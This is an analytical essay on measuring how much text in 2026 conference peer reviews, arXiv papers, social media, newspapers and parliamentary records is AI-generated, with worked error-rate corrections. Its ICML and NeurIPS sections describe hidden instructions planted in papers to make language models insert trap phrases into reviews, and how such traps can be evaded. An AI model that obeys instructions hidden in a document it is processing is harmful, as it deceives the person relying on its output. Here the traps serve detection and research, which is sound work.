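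To turn the count into an estimate, one checks how often the detector flags reviews from before ChatGPT, then applies the Rogan-Gladen correction. Emi ran EditLens on the ICLR 2022 reviews, and it labelled none of them fully AI-generated. It labelled about 1 in 10,000 heavily edited, 1 in 5,000 moderately edited and 1 in 1,000 lightly edited.

The correction also needs a detection rate, which these old reviews can't provide. Epoch AI's tests of Pangram suggest two plausible values: 100% for text written from a basic prompt, and 75% for scientific text in which a model imitated a particular author. Combining the first value with a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 gives

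(0.2097 − 0.0001) / (1 − 0.0001) = 21.0%

Combining the second with a false-positive rate ten times as high gives

(0.2097 − 0.001) / (0.75 − 0.001) = 27.9%

Almost all of the difference comes from the detection rate. The higher false-positive rate changes the result by only about 0.1 percentage points. The first pair of rates is probably more accurate for reviewers who paste in a paper and ask for a review, since few would ask the AI to imitate their own style. But Epoch AI tested a later version of Pangram's standard detector, so neither detection rate directly measures EditLens.

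Both calculations also assume that there are only two kinds of review. In fact there is a third, in which a person judged the paper and a model rewrote the text. If A, R and H are the true shares of fully AI-generated, AI-refined and human reviews, then

share labelled fully AI-generated = detection rate × A + c × R + false-positive rate × H

where c is the fraction of refined reviews that the detector labels as fully AI-generated. Suppose 35% of reviews are refined and c is 20%. If the detector makes no other errors, refined reviews account for 7 of the 21 percentage points and the true share of fully AI-generated reviews is 14%.

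An analyst can't measure c from reviews written before ChatGPT, because none of them are AI-refined. Measuring it requires having a model polish old human reviews, then counting how many the detector labels fully AI-generated.

### What the two checks can show

The ICLR 2022 test is good evidence that EditLens seldom mistakes ordinary human reviews for AI ones. An error rate of 1 in 10,000 implies that the test covered at least roughly 10,000 reviews. With no false "fully AI-generated" labels in that many reviews, the true rate of such errors is probably below 0.03%, or at most about 23 of the 75,800 reviews from 2026.

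This assumes that people still write reviews as they did in 2021. Reviewers who have picked up the style of language models might trigger the detector more often. Emi acknowledges that some old conference papers were in Pangram's training data, but doesn't say whether old reviews were. If they were, the error rate measured on them would be too low.

The test is also less independent than it may appear, because it comes from Pangram itself. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) credit the near-zero error rate on ICLR 2022 reviews to Jabarian and Imas. But the benchmark that Jabarian and Imas describe consists of 1,992 human passages from novels, news, blogs, résumés, and product and restaurant reviews, so it supports Pangram's accuracy in general, not its error rate on peer reviews.

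Baumann and colleagues also checked Pangram's labels themselves. They searched 159,775 comments by ICLR 2026 authors for accusations that a particular review was AI-generated, and confirmed 58 cases by hand. Pangram had labelled 50 of those reviews fully AI-generated and 2 fully human. If its labels were unrelated to the accusations, one would expect it to have labelled only about 12 of the 58 fully AI-generated.

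The authors who made these accusations often had concrete evidence. Some pointed to invented citations, and one reviewer admitted to using ChatGPT. In the eight cases where Pangram didn't apply the label, the authors offered only vague suspicions.

The 86% agreement is not a detection rate, because authors complain about the most obvious cases, which are probably also the easiest for a detector to flag. Some authors may have looked up Pangram's published labels before complaining, and their accusations would then not be independent evidence. The 58 cases also can't show how many of the other 15,849 flagged reviews contain a person's own judgments.

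### Written by a model or refined by one

Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026), in *Sem-Detect*, tried to separate these cases by examining a review's claims as well as its wording. They started from the observation that different models' reviews of the same paper contain similar points, while people's reviews contain more varied ones.

Their method, Sem-Detect, has a model break a review into separate claims. It then compares the reviewer's evaluations, suggestions and questions with those in three AI-written reviews that give the same paper the same score. For each claim, it finds the closest match and computes a similarity of at most 1. The average similarity is typically about 0.73 for AI reviews and 0.64 for human ones. It stays at about 0.64 when a model has polished a human review, because polishing doesn't change the reviewer's points. A classifier combines such measures with statistics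 about the wording, which help separate polished from unpolished reviews.

Duarte and colleagues applied Sem-Detect to reviews of about 600 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers and compared the results with Pangram's published labels.

| Label | EditLens | Sem-Detect |
|---|---|---|
| Fully AI-generated | 24% | 5% |
| AI-refined | 32% | 61% |
| Human | 44% | 34% |
| Any AI involvement | 56% | 66% |

The two estimates of fully AI-generated reviews differ almost fivefold, while the totals for any AI involvement differ by only 10 points. Estimating the total requires only recognising whether a model produced the wording, which both methods do fairly well. Separating fully AI-generated reviews from the rest requires determining whether a person or a model supplied the judgments. EditLens infers this from the amount of editing, while Sem-Detect relies partly on the review's claims. If a reviewer writes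 rough notes and a model turns them into polished prose, EditLens may label the review fully AI-generated while Sem-Detect labels it refined. Either way, the review counts towards the total.

Even the total share of reviews with AI involvement is uncertain, because Sem-Detect labelled 35% of human reviews AI-refined in testing. At that error rate, if every review it labelled human really was human, the 34% in the table would correspond to a true human share of 34 / 0.64, or 53%, leaving 47% with AI involvement. But Sem-Detect also labels some refined reviews human, especially when an unfamiliar model did the refining, and correcting for this raises the total again. Both methods are consistent with a total of about half or somewhat more.

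If either method's split between refined and fully AI-generated reviews is right, the other method must have mislabelled many reviews. If 24% of the reviews were fully AI-generated, Sem-Detect must have missed about four fifths of them to report 5%. In its hardest test, with new models and new prompts, it missed 35%. If Sem-Detect's split is right, EditLens must have labelled about three in ten refined reviews as fully AI-generated. That could happen if many reviewers have models completely rewrite their notes, but nobody has measured how often EditLens makes this error on ICLR reviews.

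Some real reviews may also fit neither class. Duarte and colleagues trained Sem-Detect on refined reviews for which the model was told to preserve the content, but a real reviewer can add two objections from a chatbot to three of their own. When Duarte and colleagues replaced more of the claims in human reviews with AI claims, Sem-Detect applied the AI label more often, but it still seldom did so at low and moderate fractions. Many mixed reviews probably end up in its refined class, so 61% is a doubtful estimate of the share of reviews whose judgments are entirely human.

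Emi argues from the scores that reviewers are letting AI judge papers for them. The more AI text a review contains, the higher its score, and Emi reasons that reviewers who used AI only to rephrase their opinions should give the same scores on average as everyone else. That reasoning holds only if reviewers who use AI are otherwise like those who don't. They may be more lenient, or know less about the subject and so find fewer faults.

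Baumann and colleagues measured how similar reviews of different papers are to one another. The average similarity was 0.486 among reviews that Pangram labelled fully AI-generated and 0.467 among the rest. In a controlled experiment, in which models wrote reviews from the papers alone, the average was 0.646 for GPT-5.1's reviews and 0.553 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The flagged reviews at the conference were therefore only slightly more alike than the rest, and less alike than either model's reviews in the experiment. This would make sense if many of the flagged reviews contain human judgments. But the experiment used only two models and compared each one's reviews only with its own, while reviewers use many models and prompts, which would also make their reviews less alike.

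The safest reading is that about half or more of the ICLR 2026 reviews involved AI. The share in which a model also produced the judgments could be anywhere from under a tenth to over a fifth. The 21% figure is the share of reviews that a detector flagged as fully AI-generated based on their wording, which is a narrower finding than the headline suggests.

### Comparisons with other counts

*The AI Review Lottery* (Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) used the detector GPTZero on reviews from ICLR 2024 and estimated that at least 15.8% involved AI assistance. This is a lower bound because GPTZero misses some AI-assisted reviews. Sharma and colleagues found 15.5% for the same conference using word frequencies, but their method depends on an arbitrary threshold, so the close agreement may be partly luck.

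The 15.8% figure for 2024 includes reviews that AI only assisted with, so the comparable figure for 2026 is the share of reviews with any AI involvement, which is over half. Using the 21% figure for 2026 instead would make the growth look much smaller. Part of the rise from 15.8% to over half may come from the change of detector, since EditLens has separate labels for light and moderate editing.

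In October 2025 arXiv stopped accepting unpublished review and position papers in computer science, citing a growing number of AI-generated ones, but gave no figures. To examine this policy, Elazar and Antoniak compared a detector with word frequencies. The table shows the estimated AI shares, based on titles and abstracts. Only the word-frequency estimates needed the Rogan-Gladen correction for false signals.

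| Computer-science papers on arXiv | Word frequency, 2023 | Pangram, 2023 | Word frequency, 2025 | Pangram, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review and position papers | 12.9% | 7.4% | 28.2% | 43.3% |
| Other papers | 6.2% | 2.7% | 18.9% | 23.3% |

Both methods find more AI text in review papers and a steep rise over time, but Pangram gives lower figures for 2023 and higher ones for 2025. A method that missed a fixed fraction of AI text would give lower figures in both years, so a constant miss rate alone can't explain the difference. A likely explanation is that the word-frequency method's vocabulary has become outdated as models have changed, while Pangram has kept updating its detector. Elazar and Antoniak's correction can't compensate for outdated vocabulary because it assumes that the word-frequency method misses nothing. The correction may also have left some false signal in the 2023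 estimates.

The Pangram figures also depend on a broad definition, since they describe abstracts and include papers that Pangram labelled only "Possibly AI". Counting only papers whose full text Pangram also flagged reduces the 2025 shares to about 26% for review papers and 16% for others. Pangram gave Elazar and Antoniak free credits for the study, though its lower estimates for 2023 do not suggest that it always overestimates AI use.

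The share of AI-generated papers was higher among review papers, but there were nearly twelve times as many other papers in 2025. Elazar and Antoniak estimate that AI-generated papers of other kinds outnumbered AI-generated review papers by almost six to one. Banning review papers therefore removes only a small part of what arXiv was worried about.

The philosopher Max Noichl analysed about 12,000 published papers in his field for *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated* (2026). He used MELD, a less strict, open-source detector that scores small pieces of text. He chose MELD partly because Pangram would have cost about five dollars per paper. For each source of papers, he set the threshold so that MELD wrongly flagged 1% of material from 2021 and 2022.

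This false-positive rate is a hundred times what Pangram reports for its own detector. It would be too high for accusing individual authors, since about 7% of the flags would be wrong if 12% is the raw count. For estimating a share it does little harm, because one can subtract a known error rate. MELD's developers report a detection rate of 99.7%, which gives

(0.12 − 0.01) / (0.997 − 0.01) = 11.1%

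At a detection rate of 75%, the same count would imply a share of 14.9%. Noichl suspects that MELD is weaker than Pangram on text from the newest models, so its true detection rate may well be below 99.7%. The subtraction also assumes that people still write philosophy as they did in 2021 and 2022.

Noichl set out to count any text that came from a model or passed through one, although his title describes the 12% as possibly "AI-generated". Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) describes the same figure as philosophy that involves some AI assistance, which is closer to what he measured. The 12% therefore corresponds to the "over half" at ICLR, and his estimate has no counterpart to the 21%.

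## Reviews at ICML 2026: three measurements of one conference

The estimates for ICLR 2026 all came from the text of the reviews. At ICML 2026 (the International Conference on Machine Learning, held in Seoul in July), researchers and organisers measured AI use by running a detector on a sample of reviews, surveying reviewers anonymously and hiding phrases in the papers. For reviewers who were not supposed to use AI at all, the results were about 50%, 22.5% and 1.5% respectively. The organisers had also randomly assigned some reviewers to different AI rules, which makes the detector's results more useful.

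### Two rules, partly assigned by lot

ICML banned reviewers from using language models in 2025. Before the 2026 conference, the organisers surveyed past reviewers and found them divided. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 40% of the 74 respondents to one survey strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred to be allowed some use. The organisers therefore adopted two rules.

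Under the no-AI rule, reviewers could not use a language model at any stage, although ICML excused inadvertent use through search engines and spelling or grammar checkers. Under the limited-AI rule, reviewers could use a language model to understand the paper and related work and to polish a review they had written. They could not ask it for the paper's strengths and weaknesses, questions for the authors, or an outline or draft of the review.

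Authors could insist on the no-AI rule, and did so for 29% of the 23,918 papers in the main track. Among reviewers, 16% preferred the no-AI rule, 34% preferred the limited-AI rule and half would accept either. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that this flexibility made possible. The organisers moved a random 10% of the papers whose authors accepted either rule, 1,686 papers, to the no-AI rule. They also randomly assigned reviewers who would accept either rule and whose papers all allowed AI, 1,008 to the no-AI rule and 912 to the limited-AI rule.

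The second draw is the better test of how a rule changes reviewers' behaviour, because the rules were assigned at random. But it leaves out everyone with a firm preference, so the results may not hold for reviewers in general.

### A detector on a sample of reviews

Kim and colleagues ran Pangram, the detector used for the ICLR figures, on 800 reviews drawn from across the conference and on 500 from each group of randomly assigned reviewers. In the conference-wide sample, it labelled 52.2% of the reviews of no-AI papers and 37.0% of the reviews of other papers as human-written. Among the randomly assigned reviewers, it labelled 48.2% of reviews as human-written under the no-AI rule and 35.4% under the limited-AI rule, each with a margin of error of about 4 points. It labelled the rest as AI-generated or mixed.

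The gap between papers partly reflects who reviewed them. No-AI papers went only to reviewers following the no-AI rule, many of whom had chosen it, while the other papers could go to reviewers following either rule. Pangram labelled as human-written 59.0% of reviews by people who chose the no-AI rule and got it, and 29.0% of reviews by those who chose the limited-AI rule. Comparing randomly assigned reviewers avoids this problem.

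A reviewer may have used AI even if Pangram labels the review "human". In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested Pangram on reviews from 2017 or earlier and on AI versions they made for the same papers. Pangram flagged none of the human reviews and about 98% of those that a model had written in full or expanded from a reviewer's main points. But it labelled 74.7% of reviews "human" when a model had only polished a human's text.

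The detection rate therefore depends on how reviewers use AI. If a third of the AI-assisted reviews at ICML were only polished with AI, Pangram would catch about 74% of all AI-assisted reviews. The 51.8% it flagged among reviewers randomly assigned not to use AI would then correspond to a true share of 70%. If none were only polished, the true share would be about 53%.

In the same tests, Pangram labeled 3.1% of model-refined reviews fully AI-generated when the prompt told the model to preserve the content, around 20% when looser prompts let it add material, and over 90% when it expanded a reviewer's key points. The 21% of ICLR reviews reported as fully AI-generated could therefore include many in which a person supplied the judgments.

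### What reviewers reported

After the review process ended, Kim and colleagues anonymously surveyed reviewers and the area chairs and senior area chairs who supervised them. They received 1,486 responses, 1,311 of them from reviewers. Of the respondents under the no-AI rule, 22.5% said they had used a language model. Under the limited-AI rule, 91.5% reported some use and 36.5% reported at least one forbidden use, such as brainstorming criticisms or drafting part of the review. Many mentioned their workload or said they weren't sure which uses were allowed.

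The survey's figure of 22.5% is probably too low, for several reasons. The organisers had excluded reviewers already caught breaking the no-AI rule. Only about 7% of all reviewers responded, and those who had broken a rule may have been less willing to take part or to admit it, even anonymously. Another 124 respondents said they were unsure which rule had applied to them. Reviewers honoured by the conference for good work were also overrepresented, but correcting for that raised the figure only to 23.3%.

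The exclusion can't have made a large difference. The organisers caught 506 reviewers, or between 4% and 5% of those under the no-AI rule. Counting all of them as users would raise the estimate from 22.5% to about 26%.

### Hidden phrases with a guaranteed error rate

The third measurement was designed to catch individual reviewers. The organisers hid instructions in reviewers' copies of the papers, telling any language model that processed the file to include certain phrases in its review. If a reviewer uploaded the paper and copied the model's answer, the phrases could appear in the submitted review.

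The method comes from Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews*. Its main advantage is that the risk of a false accusation doesn't depend on how people write. Suppose the organisers draw a phrase for each paper at random from a list of N phrases, and a review written without AI happens to contain m phrases from the list. Because the draw had nothing to do with the review,

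chance of a false match = m / N

For a whole conference, the expected number of false matches is the sum of m over all the human reviews, divided by N. The chance of at least one false match cannot be higher than that number. Organisers can therefore count the phrases in all the reviews and calculate this upper limit before checking which phrase belongs to which paper. If it is too high, they can leave out the reviews or phrases that contribute most to it.

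The guarantee is only useful if the list is long enough. When Rao and colleagues tried a list of 1,000 rare technical terms, the average human review contained between four and five of them, so about 0.4% of reviews would match by chance, or some 40 false accusations at a conference with 10,000 reviews. With a list of about 110,000 made-up citations, fewer than 3% of reviews contained any. The full procedure produced no false flags in 10,022 reviews from ICLR 2021 or 28,028 from ICLR 2024.

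ICML drew two phrases per paper from a list of about 170,000, which allows some 14 billion possible pairs, and flagged a review only if it contained both phrases. A human review that happened to contain eight phrases from the list would include 28 of those pairs, so its chance of being falsely flagged would be about 1 in 500 million. Across 53,000 such reviews, the chance of even one false flag would be about 1 in 10,000. The organisers calculated the same figure for the real reviews.

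The method flagged 795 reviews, or 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 under the no-AI rule. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that a person checked every case, partly to make sure the reviewer hadn't just noticed the hidden text and mentioned it. Of the 506 reviewers responsible, 398 were reviewing as a condition of submitting their own work, and ICML rejected the 497 papers linked to them. It also deleted the flagged reviews and removed 51 reviewers with more than half of their reviews flagged.

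### Why the three figures differ

| Measurement | What it counts | No-AI rule | Limited-AI rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram, randomly assigned reviewers | Reviews labelled AI-generated or mixed | 51.8% | 64.6% |
| Survey, any AI use | Reviewers who report it | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Survey, forbidden use | Reviewers who report it | 22.5% | 36.5% |
| Hidden phrases | Reviews containing both phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |

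False flags are unlikely to explain why the detector's figure for the no-AI rule is more than twice the survey's. If only 22.5% of the reviews involved AI and Pangram flagged all of them, it would also need to have flagged 38% of the human reviews to reach 51.8%. Its error rate on older human reviews was close to zero, and nothing suggests that people's own writing has changed that much. Under-reporting and an unrepresentative sample of respondents are more plausible explanations. Some reviewers may also have used a grammar checker or translation tool that runs on a language model and honestly answered that they had used no AI.

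Under the limited-AI rule, the survey instead gives the higher figure. Two thirds of all reviewers who reported using AI had used it to understand the paper, which need not leave any trace in the review. A detector can't measure that use, and it also misses much of the polishing that the rule allowed.

The hidden phrases miss far more, including reviews that a model polished without being given the paper and reviews in which the reviewer rewrote the model's answer. News of the method was public for almost the whole review period, so reviewers could have learned to avoid detection. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the method may catch only some of the most careless cases, in which the reviewer uploads the paper and pastes the answer. In trials before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time. Dividing 1.5% by 80% gives an estimate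 of 1.9%, which covers only pasted answers from reviewers who did nothing to avoid detection.

The method also seems to have missed some reviews by the 506 reviewers it detected. Only about a tenth of them had more than half of their reviews flagged. Either most of them copied an answer for only some of their papers, or the method failed to flag much of what they copied.

Punishing a reviewer requires a very low false-positive rate, but the detection rate can be low, because a missed violation does not harm an innocent reviewer. Estimating the share of AI-assisted reviews requires knowing both rates, but neither has to be especially good. The hidden phrases have a false-positive rate of almost zero and an unknown detection rate, so on their own they give only a lower bound of 1.5% on that share. If the true share is around half, they detected about one in 33 AI-assisted reviews.

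Pangram is better for estimating the share, but riskier for deciding whom to punish. At an error rate of 1 in 10,000, it would wrongly flag about five of 53,000 human reviews. Rao and colleagues point out that such errors may also affect the same people repeatedly, because a reviewer whose natural style resembles AI text could be flagged every time. A randomly drawn phrase avoids this problem.

Even a correct match doesn't show how much of the review a model wrote. This didn't matter under the no-AI rule, because any use was a violation. The limited-AI rule allowed reviewers to upload papers to some models, so the 2.9% of reviews that matched were not necessarily violations, and ICML took no action over them.

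### Comparing groups when the error rates are uncertain

Random assignment makes it possible to estimate the effect of a rule without knowing the exact share under either one. As in the Rogan-Gladen correction, the flagged fraction in each group is d × α + f × (1 − α), where d is the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. If both rates are the same in the two groups, subtracting one group's fraction from the other's gives

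observed difference = true difference × (d − f)

The observed difference is 64.6% − 51.8%, or 12.8 points, with a sampling range of roughly 7 to 19 points if the reviews are treated as independent. Since the detection rate minus the false positive rate (d − f) cannot exceed 1, the true difference is at least as large as the observed one, apart from sampling error. With a detection rate of 74% and no false positives, the true difference would be about 17 points.

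False positives alone can't create a difference between the groups if they are equally common in both. Suppose the detector catches all AI-assisted reviews but also flags 20% of human ones, perhaps because people have picked up the style of language models. The estimated share under the no-AI rule then falls from 52% to 40%, while the estimated difference between the groups rises only from 13 to 16 percentage points. Both groups reviewed at the same conference in the same year, so the comparison doesn't need a forecast of how people write without AI, which was the main weakness of the estimates for biomedical and astronomy papers.

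The argument still depends on Pangram detecting AI use at the same rate in both groups. Random assignment doesn't guarantee this, because a rule can change how people use AI as well as whether they use it. Suppose 70% of reviewers in each group used AI, but those under the no-AI rule rewrote the output more carefully. If Pangram caught 92% of AI-assisted reviews in the limited-AI group and 74% in the no-AI group, it would flag 64% of all reviews in the first group and 52% in the second. That difference would be close to the one actually measured, even though the rule had not reduced AI use at all.

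The observed 13-point difference could also be too small. Reviewers under the limited-AI rule may have used AI mostly for polishing, which Pangram often misses. Suppose 90% of them used AI and Pangram flagged 72% of those reviews, while 58% of reviewers under the no-AI rule used AI and Pangram flagged 90% of theirs. The flagged shares would be 65% and 52%, but the true difference would be 32 points.

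Kim and colleagues conclude that the rule changed how much reviewers used AI. In the survey, 62% of the reviewers who explained why they had used no AI cited the rules. This is evidence of a real reduction, though self-reports can't establish its size.

### Scores and decisions

The choice of rule had almost no effect on acceptance rates. Among papers whose authors allowed either rule, ICML accepted 27.0% of those moved to the no-AI rule and 26.5% of the rest. The average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale, and reviewers were about equally confident. Reviews of the papers under the limited-AI rule were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher. Adjusting for length halved the difference in ratings.

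Kim and colleagues also compared randomly assigned reviewers on 940 papers that had reviewers from both groups. The average difference in scores was 0.002 points, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.07. Reviews under the limited-AI rule were again slightly longer, but this time area chairs rated the two groups about equally.

These results measure the effect of the rule, which is smaller than the effect of AI use if many reviewers behave the same way under either rule. If the rule changed AI use in only 13% of reviews, an effect of about half a point on the scores of those reviews would still be consistent with the interval, because 0.07 / 0.13 is about 0.54. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the choice of rule barely affected scores, but weaker evidence that using AI makes no difference to a reviewer's judgment.

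### Objections to hidden prompts

NeurIPS later used a similar method for its 2026 conference, and some reviewers objected. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* quotes the computer scientist Sören Auer, who wrote that a trap presuming bad faith "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". Auer also initially rejected a paper because he found hidden instructions in it and assumed that its authors were trying to manipulate AI reviewers. He withdrew that judgment after finding hidden instructions in a second paper and seeing other researchers discuss them online. The NeurIPS organisers told reviewers who noticed the text not to penalise individual papers for it, but a reviewer who didn't ask the organisers might still do so.

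Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, called hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that leaves the larger problems of peer review unsolved. She also said that people put too much blame on reviewers. Nihar Shah, who was ICML's scientific integrity chair and helped develop the method, told The Transmitter that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" for its use at ICML. He said people were tired of reviewers who pasted in AI-generated reviews without any effort.

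Several respondents to the ICML survey praised the method but considered it already obsolete, because reviewers and newer models could get around it. Such evasion would lower the detection rate without raising the risk of a false accusation, so fewer flags at a later conference wouldn't show that fewer reviewers were using AI.

The guarantee against false accusations holds only if organisers draw the phrases at random from a long list. Atito said she saw the same hidden prompt in all four papers she reviewed for NeurIPS, and The Transmitter's examples are ordinary phrases a person might well write. If NeurIPS used the same phrases for every paper, the figure of 1 in 10,000 would not apply there, and the risk of a false match would depend on how often people write those phrases themselves.

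## Social media, news and parliaments: estimates from public writing

The organisers of ICML 2026 knew every reviewer, held every review and could assign rules at random. Researchers who study public writing have none of these advantages and must work with whatever text they can collect from a platform or archive. On some platforms, AI text is so rare that a detector's false positives can outnumber its true positives.

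### What gets harder outside science

Many posts are too short for a detector. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, collected 38 million comments from 51 large Reddit communities and kept the 9 million, or 24%, that had at least 250 tokens (words or pieces of words). People probably use AI less for a one-line joke than for a long answer, so the share of long comments that involve AI is a poor guide to the share among shorter ones.

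The people who write on a platform also change from month to month. A new community or many new users can change the average style, and with it the false-positive rate, even if no individual writes differently.

Deleted posts can make AI use appear to rise when it hasn't. Suppose 10% of each month's posts are AI-generated and moderators eventually remove half of those. Someone who collects three years of posts all at once will find about 5% in the oldest months and close to 10% in the newest, because moderators haven't yet removed the recent ones.

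AI use is also harder to estimate in languages other than English. On a non-English benchmark, the main detector that Visokay and colleagues used for their web estimate caught only 36% of AI texts. More than half of their non-English pages were in languages that none of their test sets covered, so they used one detection rate for all of those pages. They estimate that 17% of non-English pages involved AI in August 2026, compared with 33% of English pages. If the detector catches 70% of the AI text on non-English pages, the 17% estimate should be roughly halved.

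Platforms also decide what researchers can see. Visokay and colleagues left social media out of their estimate, partly because their archive can't reach pages behind logins or on sites that block crawlers. Studies of social media therefore depend on data dumps, research access or keyword searches, each of which covers a different part of the platform.

### Medium, Quora and Reddit up to 2024

*Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first large comparisons of AI-generated text across platforms. The researchers gathered 1.17 million articles from the blogging site Medium, 245,000 answers from the question-and-answer site Quora and 982,000 Reddit comments, all posted from January 2022 onward. They trained a detector on a mixture of human and AI texts, including old posts from the three platforms and AI versions of those posts. The detector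 was right 98% of the time on test data.

| Platform | False-positive rate | Flagged, January 2022 | Highest monthly figure | Flagged, last month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 1.82% | 1.77% | 37.0% (October 2024) | 37.0% (October 2024) |
| Quora | 1.36% | 2.06% | 39.0% (August 2023) | about 20% (October 2024) |
| Reddit | 1.70% | 1.31% | 2.95% | 2.45% (July 2024) |

False positives barely affect the estimates for Medium and Quora. Correcting for them lowers Medium's 37.0% by only about 1.2 points. Sun and colleagues suggest that the rise and fall on Quora followed the launch of the company's own AI service, Poe, which may have disappointed users, but they have no direct evidence for this. A change of models is not an obvious explanation either, because their detector still recognised text from several newer models.

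Reddit is different, because the flagged fraction is barely above the false-positive rate.

### When AI posts are rare

Suppose 1% of 100,000 posts are AI-generated, and a detector flags 90% of AI posts and 1% of human-written ones. It then flags 900 of the 1,000 AI posts and 990 of the 99,000 human-written ones, so 52% of the flagged posts are human-written. If it flagged only 50% of AI posts, that share would rise to 66%.

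The Rogan-Gladen correction still recovers the true share if the analyst knows both rates:

(0.0189 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 1.0%

If the true share is 1%, an analyst who mistakenly assumes a false-positive rate of 0.1% will estimate 2.0%, and one who mistakenly assumes 1.9% will estimate zero. If the true share were 30%, the same two mistakes would give 30.7% and 29.3%, a difference few readers would care about.

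Mistakes of this size are common when a detector is used on real pages instead of test data. Visokay and colleagues set their main detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of human benchmark texts. It flagged 4.5% of English web pages from before 2022, and 28.5% of pages from the same period that mixed English with another language. The false flags clustered on particular sites, which suggests the detector was reacting to page templates.

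Sun and colleagues' Reddit data show the same difficulty. If the detector catches 98% of AI comments, the 2.45% flagged in July 2024 and the measured false-positive rate of 1.70% imply a true share of 0.8%. But the detector flagged only about 1.3% of the collection's Reddit comments from before ChatGPT. Using that as the false-positive rate raises the estimate by half, to 1.2%. Under either estimate, more than half of the flagged comments were probably human.

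### The later Reddit study

To avoid false positives, La Cava and colleagues dropped short comments and flagged a comment only if their detector, Fast-DetectGPT, gave it at least a 99% probability of being AI text. The detector needs no training examples. It measures how predictable a text is to a small language model, compared with slightly altered versions of the same text.

Even by this standard, some communities had noticeable peaks between 2022 and 2024. The highest monthly figures were 8.5% in r/teenagers, 7.7% in r/malefashionadvice and 6.3% in r/askscience. The figure never exceeded 1.3% in r/politics, and it was very low in forums on mental health and suicide.

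La Cava and colleagues call their estimates very conservative and note that lowering the threshold from 99% to 95% doubles them. This shows how sensitive the estimates are to the threshold, but not which threshold is more accurate. The extra comments could be AI text that the stricter threshold missed or human text that the looser one wrongly flagged, and we can't determine which without a measured false-positive rate.

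The figure for r/teenagers looks especially doubtful. The detector flagged comments there that were written even before ChatGPT's release, and these were repetitive and lacked punctuation. La Cava and colleagues attribute them to early text generators. But a teenager's repetitive typing is also very predictable, and a detector that relies on predictability could easily misclassify it as AI.

### Political posts on X before the 2024 election

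*Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) examined 24.7 million posts from July to September 2024 about the US presidential election. The researchers trained a text detector on 12,000 human posts about the 2020 election and 12,000 imitations by four language models. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether each image was AI-generated. In testing, both methods scored 0.96 out of 1 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed AI items and false flags.

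The detectors flagged 1.37% of the texts and 12.33% of the images. These are raw figures, and the one for text is weak evidence of the true share. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human posts can still get an excellent score on a test with equal numbers of human and AI posts, but those errors alone would account for most of the 1.37%. The share of human posts wrongly flagged can't be much higher than 1.37%, because the detector flagged only that fraction of all posts. The true share of AI text could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to 1.4%, or higher if the detector misses many AI posts.

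The image figure is more reliable. With a detection rate of 96% and a false-positive rate of 4%, the corrected share would be about 9%. However, the human-made images in the test came from a general collection of web pictures, and GPT-4o may make more mistakes on the edited photos and memes that people share during a campaign.

Chen and colleagues also report that about 3% of text sharers account for 80% of the AI texts, and 10% of image sharers for 80% of the AI images. AI content was much less concentrated than these figures suggest, because the 3% must refer to everyone who posted text, including accounts with no flagged texts. About 171,000 accounts posted at least one flagged text, and there were only about 339,000 such texts in all. If 3% of those accounts had posted 80% of the flagged texts, there would be too few left for each of the other accounts to have posted one. Three percent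 of all 3.1 million accounts is 93,000, or more than half of the accounts with any flagged text. For images, the equivalent is a little over 40%.

### Newspapers and parliaments

News articles are long enough for good detectors, and publishers keep them online. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports a scan of 186,000 articles published online by 1,500 newspapers in the summer of 2025. Pangram labelled about 9% as partly or fully AI-generated, with higher rates at small local papers and on topics such as weather and technology. Even at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about one in a hundred flagged articles would be a mistake. Missed articles would change the estimate more. If Pangram detected 75% of the articles involving AI, the true share would be about 12%.

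The same audit covered 45,000 opinion pieces from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*. These pieces were 6.4 times as likely to contain AI text as news articles in the same papers. False flags can't explain this ratio, because they would pull it towards 1. In a manual check of 200 flagged articles, 96.5% of the authors had not disclosed any AI use.

Parliaments also keep complete archives, with texts from well before ChatGPT. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) studied written statements from the UK Parliament and motions from Sweden's Riksdag up to April 2026. Their detector adds up weights for single words and word pairs, so anyone can see why it flagged a text. They trained it on human texts from earlier years and on texts that AI models had expanded from short summaries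 of those human texts.

They ran it in two ways, to judge each text as a whole and to flag any text in which at least one paragraph looked AI-generated.

| Texts | Method | 2021 (UK) or 2021–22 (Sweden) | 2026 (UK) or 2025–26 (Sweden) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK statements | Whole text | 0.13% | 2.1% |
| UK statements | Any paragraph | 2.4% | 15.5% |
| Swedish motions | Whole text | 0.03% | 6.5% |
| Swedish motions | Any paragraph | 1.0% | 9.4% |

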